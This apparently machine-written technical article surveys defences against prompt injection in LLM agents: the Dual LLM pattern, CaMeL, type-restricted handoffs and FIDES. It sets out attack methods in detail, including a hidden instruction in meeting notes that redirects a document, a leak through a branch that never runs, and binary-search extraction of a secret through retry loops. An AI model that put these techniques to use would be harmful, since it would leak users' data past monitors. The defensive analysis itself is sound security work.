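# Verifying isolation of privileged and untrusted model components in LLM pipelines

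## Splitting the model that acts from the model that reads

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software functions, called tools, that can search a mailbox, open a file, send a message or move money. The model only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The application gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model outputs either an ordinary reply or a structured request to call one tool with certain arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

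Much of what the tools return is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or tool output that someone other than the user or operator could have written. This content goes into the same prompt as the user's request. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by hiding instructions in content the model was only meant to read, so that the model follows them. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. A language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token in a sequence, so it may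 never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Filters that look for injected prompts miss some of them, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a 95% catch rate a failing grade in web security. Asking the user to approve every action is also unreliable, because people who see many approval boxes learn to click "OK".

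### The Dual LLM pattern

In April 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way to build assistants without solving prompt injection first. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, takes it for granted that a model which reads untrusted content may come under an attacker's control at any moment, and removes its means of doing damage. The design has two models and one ordinary program:

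- The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content. It holds no tools and only returns values.
- The interpreter is conventional code, with no language model in it, that stores values and carries out tool calls. Willison's word for it is "controller".

The interpreter keeps the two models apart by using variables. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The interpreter fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1, and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The interpreter inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. When the privileged model requests that $VAR2 be displayed, the interpreter shows the summary directly to the user, so the privileged model never reads the email or the summary.

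Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model's task is to pick from a fixed set of categories. The interpreter can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Free text must never reach the privileged model, even after other models have processed it, because an injected instruction can make the quarantined model output a new injection for whichever model reads its answer next.

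Willison also described the proposal as "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and every feature a developer adds later could accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model. The design also trusts whatever the user types, so a stranger's text reaches the privileged model if the user pastes it in.

### Bob's address

The following example shows what the split does and does not protect. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The Dual LLM pattern handles this request as follows.

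1. The interpreter gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest meeting notes. The interpreter finds them and stores the text as $VAR1.
3. The privileged model requests the name of the document that Bob wanted, as found in $VAR1. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name, which the interpreter stores as $VAR2.
4. A second query to the quarantined model returns Bob's email address, stored as $VAR3.
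5. The privileged model requests the file whose name is in $VAR2. The interpreter fetches it and stores it as $VAR4.
6. The privileged model requests an email to $VAR3 with $VAR4 attached. Only now does the interpreter replace the variable names with their contents, and the email goes out.

Suppose someone else who can edit the notes has hidden an instruction in them to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it has no tool for deleting files. It can only return odd text, which ends up in $VAR2 or $VAR3, where the interpreter treats it as a file name or an address. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the files are not deleted.

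Now suppose the same person wants the document. The attacker can hide an instruction in the notes telling the quarantined model to return a different address, or just state falsely that Bob has a new address, which the model would then extract correctly. Either way, the six steps run in the order the user intended, but the document goes to the attacker. Checking that $VAR3 has the form of an email address does not help, because the attacker's address has that form too. The file name also comes from the notes, so the attacker can choose which document to receive.

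The example comes from Google DeepMind researchers, who used it to introduce CaMeL, a successor design that tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) accepted the criticism within weeks in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and called the problem a "new-to-me flaw in my design".

In computer security, control flow is which steps the agent takes and in what order, and data flow is which values reach which steps. An attacker can corrupt the data without changing the steps, just as someone who fills the sugar jar with salt ruins the cake without changing the recipe. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), separating the two models blocks attacker-controlled control flow, but stopping attacker-controlled data flow requires another mechanism that tracks where values go. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) reaches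 the same boundary in a formal model, in which an injection against a dual-model agent can only corrupt an answer.

A corrupted answer can cost the user money. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "correction" in the transaction data changes the total. The agent picks the right tool and colleague but sends the wrong amount. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, points out that such an attack needs no malicious instruction. The attacker only has to replace the payee's bank account number with their own, which leaves no suspicious sentence for a filter to find. *AttriGuard* (2026) notes that removing tools also does little when the attack uses the same tools as the task.

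### Four claims about the split

A vendor who says that an agent "isolates untrusted content" may be making any of four claims, and an inspector needs to know which.

1. Untrusted text never enters the privileged model's prompt.
2. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the monitor, the code that allows or denies each one.
4. The values used in calls are fit for their use.

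The claim that the privileged prompt contains no untrusted text covers tool names and descriptions as well as emails and web pages. Agents usually place these names and descriptions in the planning model's prompt, and *SPA* treats the descriptions as a separate attack surface. If a third party wrote one of them, the privileged prompt contains untrusted text before the agent opens any messages.

It is usually easy to check in the configuration file that the quarantined model has no tools, but other parts of the system can still act on its output. If the user's display loads images automatically, it will contact the server named in any image link in a summary, and that link can contain private data. Dongol therefore assumes that showing the user a reply has no effect an attacker can observe. The quarantined model also has access to whatever the interpreter has given it. In *Design Patterns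 for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts replies, and warn that an injected draft could hide sensitive data in the text or carry a new injection to the user's coworkers.

Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the claim that every access to a tool or source goes through the monitor. The claim fails if any route bypasses the monitor. Dongol's examples are an agent with a browser that the monitor does not control and a retrieval system that carries memory from one session into the next. The monitor must also decide whether to allow a read before the content reaches the model.

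The claims about the prompt, the tools and the monitor are structural, so an inspector can verify them by looking at how the parts connect, without reading the meeting notes or knowing who Bob is. Whether a value is fit for its use depends on its meaning, so nobody can judge $VAR3 without some independent knowledge of Bob's address. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observed in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that a system can damage the integrity of its data without an attacker, just by computing something wrongly, so a strong guarantee of integrity amounts to a proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a language model extracting an address from someone's notes.

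### Labels and what they cannot settle

Engineers can still track where a value came from by attaching a label, also called taint, that records whether the value is untrusted, secret or both. A value derived from several others gets a combination of their labels. In Costa and colleagues' system, a text may be read only by people who may read all of its sources. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text that draws on both. For trust, the label includes everyone who could write to any of the sources, so if those same groups could write to the two documents, any of the four people may have influenced the text. Since no one can tell precisely which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, Costa and colleagues' system gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt.

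In Bob's case the notes are untrusted, so $VAR3 is correctly labeled untrusted. The label is not very informative, because Bob's real address would get the same one. A monitor that blocks sending documents to untrusted addresses prevents the theft but also blocks what the user asked for.

Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. A bank clerk who receives a payment instruction by letter endorses it after calling the customer on the number in the bank's files. An agent could endorse $VAR3 after comparing it with the user's address book or showing it to the user for approval. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) treats endorsement as the standard way to relax an integrity policy that would otherwise be too rigid to use. Endorsement is also easy to get wrong. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti,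 Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a password checker that endorses any guess it receives before comparing it with the stored password. Earlier label-checking systems accepted this program, even though faulty code elsewhere can pass it the stored password as the guess and so log in someone who doesn't know the password.

Labels on values also miss implicit flows, in which information passes through the choice of a branch instead of through a copied value. If a clinic's receptionist books a patient with an oncologist, anyone who sees the booking can guess the diagnosis, though nobody has copied a word of the medical file. Suppose the user had told the agent to send the document to Bob, or to Alice if the notes show that Bob has left the company, and had typed in both addresses. Both addresses would be trusted, but the notes would still decide who gets the document. Costa and colleagues acknowledge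 that their guarantee covers only values that the program copies, and that an observer of the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from the agent's choices.

The property that would rule out both kinds of influence is noninterference: changing inputs of one class cannot change outputs of another. Anonymous exam marking aims at this, since a different name on the cover sheet should leave the mark as it was. For an agent with trusted input *t* and untrusted input *u*, the requirement is that

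out(*t*, *u*₁) = out(*t*, *u*₂) for every *t*, *u*₁ and *u*₂,

where "out" stands for the outputs that need protection. If those outputs are only the names of the tools called and their order, the plan for Bob's document comes close to meeting the requirement, because the agent searches, queries, fetches and sends whatever the notes contain. If they include the recipient, the plan fails, and it ought to fail, since the user wanted the notes to determine the recipient. The same thing happens with secrets. Dongol considers an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free hours. Noninterference forbids any reply that depends on the calendar, so it rejects the assistant for doing its job.

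### Four ways to check

Design inspection means reading the code and configuration to find every path by which text can reach the privileged prompt and every component that can call a tool. It works well for checking the three structural claims if the deployed system matches the inspected design.

A proof replaces the system with a mathematical model and shows that a property holds for every possible input, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Noninterference needs a proof because, as Sabelfeld and Myers explain, confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible runs, not of any single run. Suppose a public flag starts at 0, and a program sets it to 1 if a secret is true and otherwise does nothing. When the secret is false, the program makes no forbidden assignment, but an observer who sees the flag still at 0 learns the secret. The weakness of a proof is that the deployed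 software may differ from the model. Dongol lists seven assumptions, including complete mediation, that a real system must satisfy before the theorems apply to it.

Testing means running the actual system against attacks. Several research groups use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of agent tasks with injected attacks, which makes their results roughly comparable. A good score shows that the benchmark's attacks failed. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recently published defences.

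An agent's run can leave behind logs of prompts, answers and tool calls, and sometimes a provenance record, which lists the sources that a value or an action was derived from. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use, partly because attackers tend to need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. These records may be the only evidence available to an outsider who has no access to the code, but they cover only actual runs, and the operator under inspection usually keeps them.

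## The CaMeL interpreter and the leaks found in it

CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") keeps the two models of the Dual LLM pattern and also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to defend against attacks like the theft of Bob's document. Other researchers have since rerun it, built on it and studied its code, and in 2026 one group described two ways a secret can leak despite the labels.

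### From the user's request to a tool call

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short Python program before the agent reads any untrusted content. According to Willison, the designers chose Python because language models already write it well. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter instead of the standard Python one. This interpreter parses the program into a tree of statements and expressions and processes it one node at a time. At each node it can do extra work, such as recording which variables were used to compute a new variable.

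For Bob's document, the plan could look like this (with simplified function names):

```
notes    = get_latest_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter calls the quarantined model like any other function, and as in the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model never reads its answers. Willison points out that this also helps privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model doesn't receive the user's notes or files. The quarantined model could be smaller and run on the user's own computer, since extracting an address is easier than planning.

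Plans may use only a small part of Python. They cannot define functions or use recursion, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a rival design based on Scala. The interpreter also rejects arbitrary `while` loops (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). These limits make a plan fairly easy for a person to read.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL meets this definition because untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new branch. Bob's plan has no branches, so an inspector who reads it knows that the agent will send at most one email, whatever the notes contain.

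### Labels and policies

CaMeL's labels, which its designers call capabilities, have two parts: the sources a value came from and the readers who may see it. When the interpreter computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels much as Costa and colleagues' system does, adding up the sources and keeping only the shared readers:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

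Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that takes the requested call, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In an example from Willison, the agent may always read the latest email but may send one only to a trusted recipient, and the system can ask the user about an unknown address. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a policy based on readers, which stops the agent from emailing anything derived from private data to someone not authorized to read that data.

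A policy of this kind can protect Bob's document. Suppose that the user, Bob and a colleague named Carol can all read and edit the meeting notes, but only the user and Bob can open the document. The interpreter would then hold these labels just before the email goes out:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | meeting notes | user, Bob, Carol |
| `name` | meeting notes | user, Bob, Carol |
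| `address` | meeting notes | user, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | meeting notes, file store | user, Bob |

The policy allows the email if `address` is Bob's, because he is one of the document's permitted readers. It denies the email if Carol has edited the notes so that `address` is her own or a stranger's. The policy could not distinguish these cases from the sources alone, so it checks the document's sharing list, which contains Bob's real address and which Carol cannot edit.

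The policy has two gaps. If Bob asked for the document because he has no access to it, his real address fails the check too, and the agent must ask the user. Carol can also replace the document's name with that of another file that Bob is allowed to read, and the policy will let the agent send him the wrong file.

### Reviewing one call

The interpreter keeps a data-flow graph in which each value points back to the values it came from. A reviewer can check the `send_email` call by following these links back from its arguments. The recipient traces back to a question put to the quarantined model, and from there to the meeting notes. The attachment traces back to the file store and, through the file's name, to the same notes.

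The graph shows the reviewer that the user did not type the recipient's address, that the address was derived from no outside text except the notes, and that the notes also influenced the choice of file. The reviewer can also work out which labels the policy function should have received and rerun the function to see whether it gives the same decision. The graph does not show whether the quarantined model copied the address correctly or obeyed a hidden instruction, because the links are the same in both cases.

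All of this depends on the labels that the tools attach. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL treats the output of some tools as trusted. A reviewer therefore needs a list of those tools and the reason for trusting each one. If the notes tool were on the list by mistake, the graph would show the address as trusted.

The reviewer must also check whether any policies are enabled. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without them, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) also left them out when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They point out that a policy for "send email" can rely on what the tool does, while a mouse click may log the user in or delete data depending on what is on the screen. Without policies, CaMeL still protects the control flow, but it doesn't stop the document from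 being sent to Carol.

Operators have reasons to leave policies off. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. The policy checks also block legitimate work. In a rerun on AgentDojo's banking tasks, they roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

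### Labels that follow conditions

In NORMAL mode, CaMeL's labels follow only the data, as in Bob's plan. In STRICT mode, the interpreter also labels values with the conditions that control them, as Dongol explains.

The two modes differ on the request to send the document to Bob, or to Alice if Bob has left. If the agent chooses Alice because of the notes, NORMAL mode labels the recipient as trusted, because the user supplied the address. STRICT mode adds the notes to the recipient's sources, because the choice of address depended on them. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would allow the email in NORMAL mode and deny it in STRICT mode.

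Such choices are common. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average 52 lines, with about five tool calls and nearly four conditional branches. An inspector who relies on the graph therefore needs to know which mode the interpreter used. In NORMAL mode, the graph for an email to Alice would not show that the notes influenced the choice of recipient.

CaMeL's designers knew that conditions can leak secrets. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), which studies how to infer an agent's policies through a shared graphics processor, they analyzed three routes:

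- A plan can contact an outside server only if a secret condition is true. The server's owner learns the secret from whether the request arrives, even if the request contains nothing private.
- A step can fail for some values of a secret, so that the actions an observer sees afterward are different.
- A program with access to a clock can time work whose length depends on a secret.

STRICT mode is meant to prevent leaks through conditional requests and failures. The designers left the clock out of the interpreter to address the timing example. Dongol has since proved in a formal model that a branching plan can leak when labels track only the flow of data, but leaves STRICT mode to future work.

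### The branch that does not run

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can leak information through conditions even when it tracks them. In their example, an agent manages a customer's account, and an attacker wants to know whether the balance is above a threshold.

The obvious attempt at a leak is a plan that emails the attacker if the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks this email. The message is fixed text, but the condition reads the balance, so the interpreter treats everything inside the conditional block as secret. Garby and colleagues do not name a mode, but STRICT mode is meant to block emails like this. In NORMAL mode the email would go out, since neither its text nor its recipient comes from the balance.

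The leak needs two extra variables, `tmp` and `rich`. Both start out true and public, and only the balance is secret. The table below traces the program for both possible answers.

| Step in the program | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set `tmp` and `rich` to true | Both true and public | Both true and public |
| 2. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false | `tmp` becomes false and secret | Skipped: `tmp` stays true and public |
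| 3. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false | Skipped: `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and public |
| 4. If `rich` is true, email the attacker | The email goes out | No email |

The attacker receives the email only if the balance is above the threshold. The interpreter allows the email because the last condition tests only `rich`, which is labeled public in both columns. With a large balance, `rich` should have become secret at step 3, since a smaller balance would have given it a different value. But the interpreter raises a variable's label only when it carries out an assignment, and here it skipped the assignment.

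This problem affects any monitor that watches only the steps a program actually takes. Garby and colleagues trace the example to a 1974 paper by Fenton and a 1976 version by Denning, who rewrote it as ordinary program code.

The same rule should also produce wrong trust labels, even in an ordinary plan. Programmers often set a default value and change it if some condition holds. For the choice between Bob and Alice, the plan might set the recipient to Bob and change it to Alice if the notes show that Bob has left. In STRICT mode, the interpreter adds the notes to the recipient's sources only if it makes the change. If it skips the change, it still labels the recipient as coming only from the user. Carol could then delete the sentence about Bob's departure, and the document would go to Bob's old address without the recipient's label showing that the notes had affected the choice.

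The leak of the balance is harder to exploit. A hidden instruction in an email cannot make CaMeL run the four-step program, because the privileged model writes the plan without reading the email. The attacker would need another way to influence the plan, such as text that the user pastes into the request. A corrupted plan could then use the untaken branch to get around CaMeL's policies, even though Nikolaou and colleagues count it among CaMeL's strengths that the policies can block some unsafe actions after an attacker has corrupted the plan.

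One repair is a rule called "no high upgrade", which Austin and Flanagan introduced in 2009 and Garby and colleagues use in their own system. It stops a program that tries to change a public variable under a secret condition. With this rule, the program in the example stops at step 2 if the balance is above the threshold and runs to the end otherwise. The attacker gets no email in either case.

Another option is to examine both branches of every conditional before the plan runs and raise the label of each variable that either branch could change. This is fairly practical because CaMeL's language is small. It would be much harder if plans could define functions and pass them around. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* notes that precise analysis of such programs can take exponential time.

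### The loop around the interpreter

Under "no high upgrade", anyone who can see whether the program stopped still learns whether the balance is above the threshold. Many formal guarantees allow this because they rule out secrets affecting a program's results, but not secrets affecting whether it finishes. Such a leak usually reveals about one bit per run, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

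CaMeL can run a plan more than once. If an attempt fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another, and this code does not track labels. Garby and colleagues point out that whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and that the retry loop can use that outcome without restriction. Code that chooses each new question based on the last answer can then extract the whole secret.

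It needs few attempts, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. For a balance in whole dollars below $1,048,576, or 2²⁰, the first question would be whether the balance is at least $524,288. If so, the next would be whether it is at least $786,432. Twenty answers give the exact amount. The answers accumulate outside the interpreter, where values have no labels, so a later plan could contain the balance as an ordinary public number.

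A limit on retries reduces the damage, since *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ values. An inspector should check whether such a limit exists and whether it resets with each request.

Unlike the leak from the untaken branch, this one affects both modes, because the loop is outside the interpreter. A plan can also make a refusal depend on a secret in either mode. For example, it could email the balance to an unauthorized reader only if the balance is above the threshold. In NORMAL mode, the policy blocks this email because it contains the balance. In STRICT mode, the policy would block even an email with fixed text, because the condition makes the email secret.

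The retries also create a path from untrusted content to the privileged model. The model needs the error message to repair a failed plan, and error messages often repeat the data that caused them. In Bob's case, a "file not found" error could include the file name, which came from the notes. An instruction hidden in that name would reach the privileged model's prompt.

CaMeL's designers recognized this risk and had the system censor error messages before the next attempt. Garby and colleagues call this an attempt to minimize the problem and note that it has no formal guarantee. A censored message still reveals that something failed. Carol could put the name of a nonexistent file in the notes, and the failure would make the privileged model write a new plan, even without reading any of her text. Only the first plan is therefore independent of untrusted content, but each new attempt starts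 with clean labels, as if nothing untrusted had influenced it. A retry can also repeat actions the failed attempt already carried out, such as sending an email.

Garby and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about information flow covers only the flows that are tracked, and that tracking is rarely complete. An inspection therefore has to include both the interpreter and the code that starts and restarts it, handles its errors and displays its results. Some channels lie outside the software altogether. The attack in *PolicySniff* times other programs on the graphics processor that runs the model, which labels on Python variables cannot prevent.

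Tracking can also fail inside the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found that when a plan inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. Programs often build text this way. For example, a short CaMeL plan printed by Nikolaou and colleagues does so to put messages from a chat channel into the quarantined model's prompt. The fault is in how labels follow data, so it does not depend on how STRICT mode treats conditions.

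Auditors would have trouble finding such faults from a description of the design. CaMeL has no formal definition of how labels should behave, so in practice its Python code is the only complete statement of the rules, and auditors have no specification to check it against. Debenedetti and colleagues called formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. The four-step program is a counterexample to noninterference because changing the secret balance changes whether the attacker gets an email, so a proof of noninterference for the interpreter would have had to address Fenton's example.

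## Letting only numbers, booleans and fixed choices cross

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan before any model reads the untrusted content. This works when the user's request determines the steps, as in sending Bob a document, but it works badly for an agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers, because the steps depend on the contents of the report.

Two designs from 2025 pass the privileged model some information about untrusted content through a channel narrow enough to measure. Both extend the exception in Willison's Dual LLM pattern for answers picked from a fixed set.

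### Types that have no room for a sentence

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send the privileged model four types of value:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, which can have decimals
- booleans, which are either true or false
- enums, which are choices from a finite list of strings that the developer wrote and vetted in advance

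The paper argues that an instruction needs some free text, which numbers, booleans and fixed choices cannot contain. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose which of the developer's strings to send but cannot write a new one. The quarantined model can send several values together, in what the paper calls a handoff. It can also store free text in variables that the privileged model passes on without reading. If the handoff is empty, the design is the same as the Dual LLM pattern.

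The argument holds only if the values are limited in size. Anyone can write a text as one long number by giving each letter a numeric code, and a language model may be able to decode it. A long list of small numbers has the same problem, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. Their general rule sets no maximum for a single integer, though some fields in their agents have a range, such as 0 to 10. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about a similar channel and accepts only bounded integers, decimals of fixed precision, closed lists of choices and collections with a maximum length. An inspector should check the limits as well as the types.

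### Fixing a bug without reading the report

The hardest test in Jacob and colleagues' paper is a bug-fixing agent. They started from mini-swe-agent, an existing agent that reads a bug report and then runs shell commands in a copy of the code. Anyone can post a bug report on most open-source projects, so a hidden instruction could reach a model that can run any command. The defended version divides the work:

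1. The quarantined model reads the report, explores a copy of the code and fills in a handoff. The handoff gives the bug's category, the expected scope of the fix and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role from a fixed list.
2. Ordinary code replaces the file numbers with file paths, using an index made before the run.
3. A planner model, which sees the handoff but not the report, explores a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans in plain English.
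4. A judge model reads the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged model receives the handoff and the winning plan, and writes the fix in another clean copy.

The plans are free text, but the attacker cannot put an instruction in them because the planner never sees the report. Because the quarantined model can run shell commands here, an inspector must check that the model's copy of the code is in a sealed container without passwords or network access, and that only the handoff and the judge's number get out.

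For the experiment, the researchers took 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects such as Django. They added an instruction to each report to create an unrelated file, and counted an attack as successful if the file appeared in the submitted fix. They measured normal performance separately, without attacks, by running the benchmark's own tests on the fixes. They also built a calendar agent and a shopping agent:

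| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |

The defended bug fixer solved 81 of the 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended one. An earlier version of the paper, using Claude Sonnet 4, reported a larger drop, from 49.7% to 14.6%. The researchers attributed the drop to losing the report's wording, which often helps to locate a bug. The other two agents lost nothing because the channel can carry the information their tasks need. The calendar agent needs only the times the other person suggests. The shopping agent gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it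 is, and then uses the medians.

The tests recorded no successful attacks, which follows from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software implements it. Jacob and colleagues counted only attacks that give the agent a new task, not content that is merely false. In the shopping test, the attacker wanted to stop the agent from buying the right product and controlled one review of it. A hijacked quarantined model could still have scored that review at zero. One low score barely moves the median of many reviews, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can set the median.

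### How FIDES hides untrusted values

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) is the agent design in Costa and colleagues' paper. Its privileged model chooses one tool call at a time and receives results along the way, as an ordinary agent does, rather than writing a whole plan in advance.

Every message and tool result has a label, and the conversation has the combined label of everything in it. The conversation normally starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares each part's label with the conversation's. If adding a part would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, the code stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of emails, for example, the model might see the dates but only variable names for the subject lines and bodies.

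As in the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it or query the quarantined model about it. It can also inspect the variable, which adds the contents to the conversation and changes the conversation's label accordingly. FIDES therefore allows untrusted text into the privileged prompt and relies on policies to restrict what the agent can do afterward.

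One policy allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data produced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues tested variants of these policies on AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose model could inspect hidden text and then continue. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

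Under the same kind of checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent in three of the four task areas. In banking, for instance, it completed 52.5% of tasks, compared with the basic agent's 37.5%. The basic agent did better on travel tasks, where many tools were allowed to run in an untrusted conversation.

The count of zero excludes attacks that only change an answer's wording, such as making the assistant recommend a particular destination. The tested policies also wouldn't have protected Bob's document. They allow an email if its recipients may read the contents, or if the model chose to send it while the conversation was trusted, regardless of how the arguments are labeled. If the false address stays in a variable, the conversation remains trusted and the document goes to Carol. FIDES can also require a trusted recipient, but that would block Bob's real address too.

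### The guarantee and the code that enforces it

Costa and colleagues state their security guarantee for one agent loop, in which the agent can query the model, call a tool or finish. They call the property explicit secrecy. Take one possible run, and let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. If two sets of stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, contain the same public data, they must still do so after those calls:

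*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂),

where ≈ means "has the same public data as". Since *g* describes a fixed sequence of calls, the property does not cover implicit flows. Full noninterference would, but according to Costa and colleagues it would essentially forbid any tool with public effects after the agent has used a tool that may read secrets.

Garby and colleagues describe the result as a noninterference theorem for one specific loop, in which the tools may vary but the control structure is fixed. The FIDES paper defines the property formally but gives no proof that the loop satisfies it. It also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but the output of deployed models is usually partly random. An auditor would have to check that the deployed software follows this loop and that no other code, such as a retry loop like CaMeL's, surrounds it.

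Later papers disagree about what enforces FIDES's policies. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, write that the language model does all of the enforcement, which would make it vulnerable to anyone who can confuse the model. Kravchenko and colleagues write that FIDES controls tool calls deterministically.

The FIDES paper supports Kravchenko and colleagues. In its pseudocode, the model proposes a tool call, and the loop runs the tool only if a policy function accepts the call. The model takes no part in this check. Shim and colleagues made their statement without including FIDES in their experiments. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's documentation also places enforcement before a sensitive tool runs.

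The model still chooses which calls to propose, so it can propose a harmful call that the policy allows. Kravchenko and colleagues tested two FIDES configurations on 20 simulated office workflows, using policies they wrote themselves. Attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, the prompt and the configuration. The code could not enforce some rules that the workflows needed, such as exactly who could receive a document and which step had to come first, because the policies left them out.

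### The optional rule for small values

Suppose a user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The privileged model's next step depends on this comparison, but the rating comes from an untrusted page. In FIDES, the privileged model can query the quarantined model for a boolean and then inspect the answer. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a required format, ensures that the answer is either true or false.

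FIDES can add the type to the value's label, making it "untrusted, public, boolean". A policy may then let this value influence a booking while rejecting an untrusted string, because a boolean gives an attacker only one bit of influence.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it. Their results provide no evidence about how safe this rule is. Garby and colleagues object that the rule is hard to audit, because a reviewer of a given run cannot tell whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

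FIDES's labels also do not record how many untrusted values were combined. Combining two or a hundred untrusted booleans still gives the type "boolean", so limiting the total requires a separate count.

### Counting the bits

A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a four-way category carries at most 2. If the quarantined model sorts 100 emails into four categories, the full list of labels carries at most 200 bits. This limit holds even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model.

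*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) derives the same kind of limit from information theory. If a deterministic filter stands between the model and the rest of the system, the limit is set by the number of different outputs the filter can produce, including a refusal. A four-way category that can also produce a visible error has five outcomes, so it carries up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per email, or 232 bits over 100 emails. The limit stays at 200 bits if the filter replaces every invalid answer with one of the four categories.

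The same calculation works for the agents described above. The last row assumes a project with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each and leaves out the region's role.

| What crosses | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
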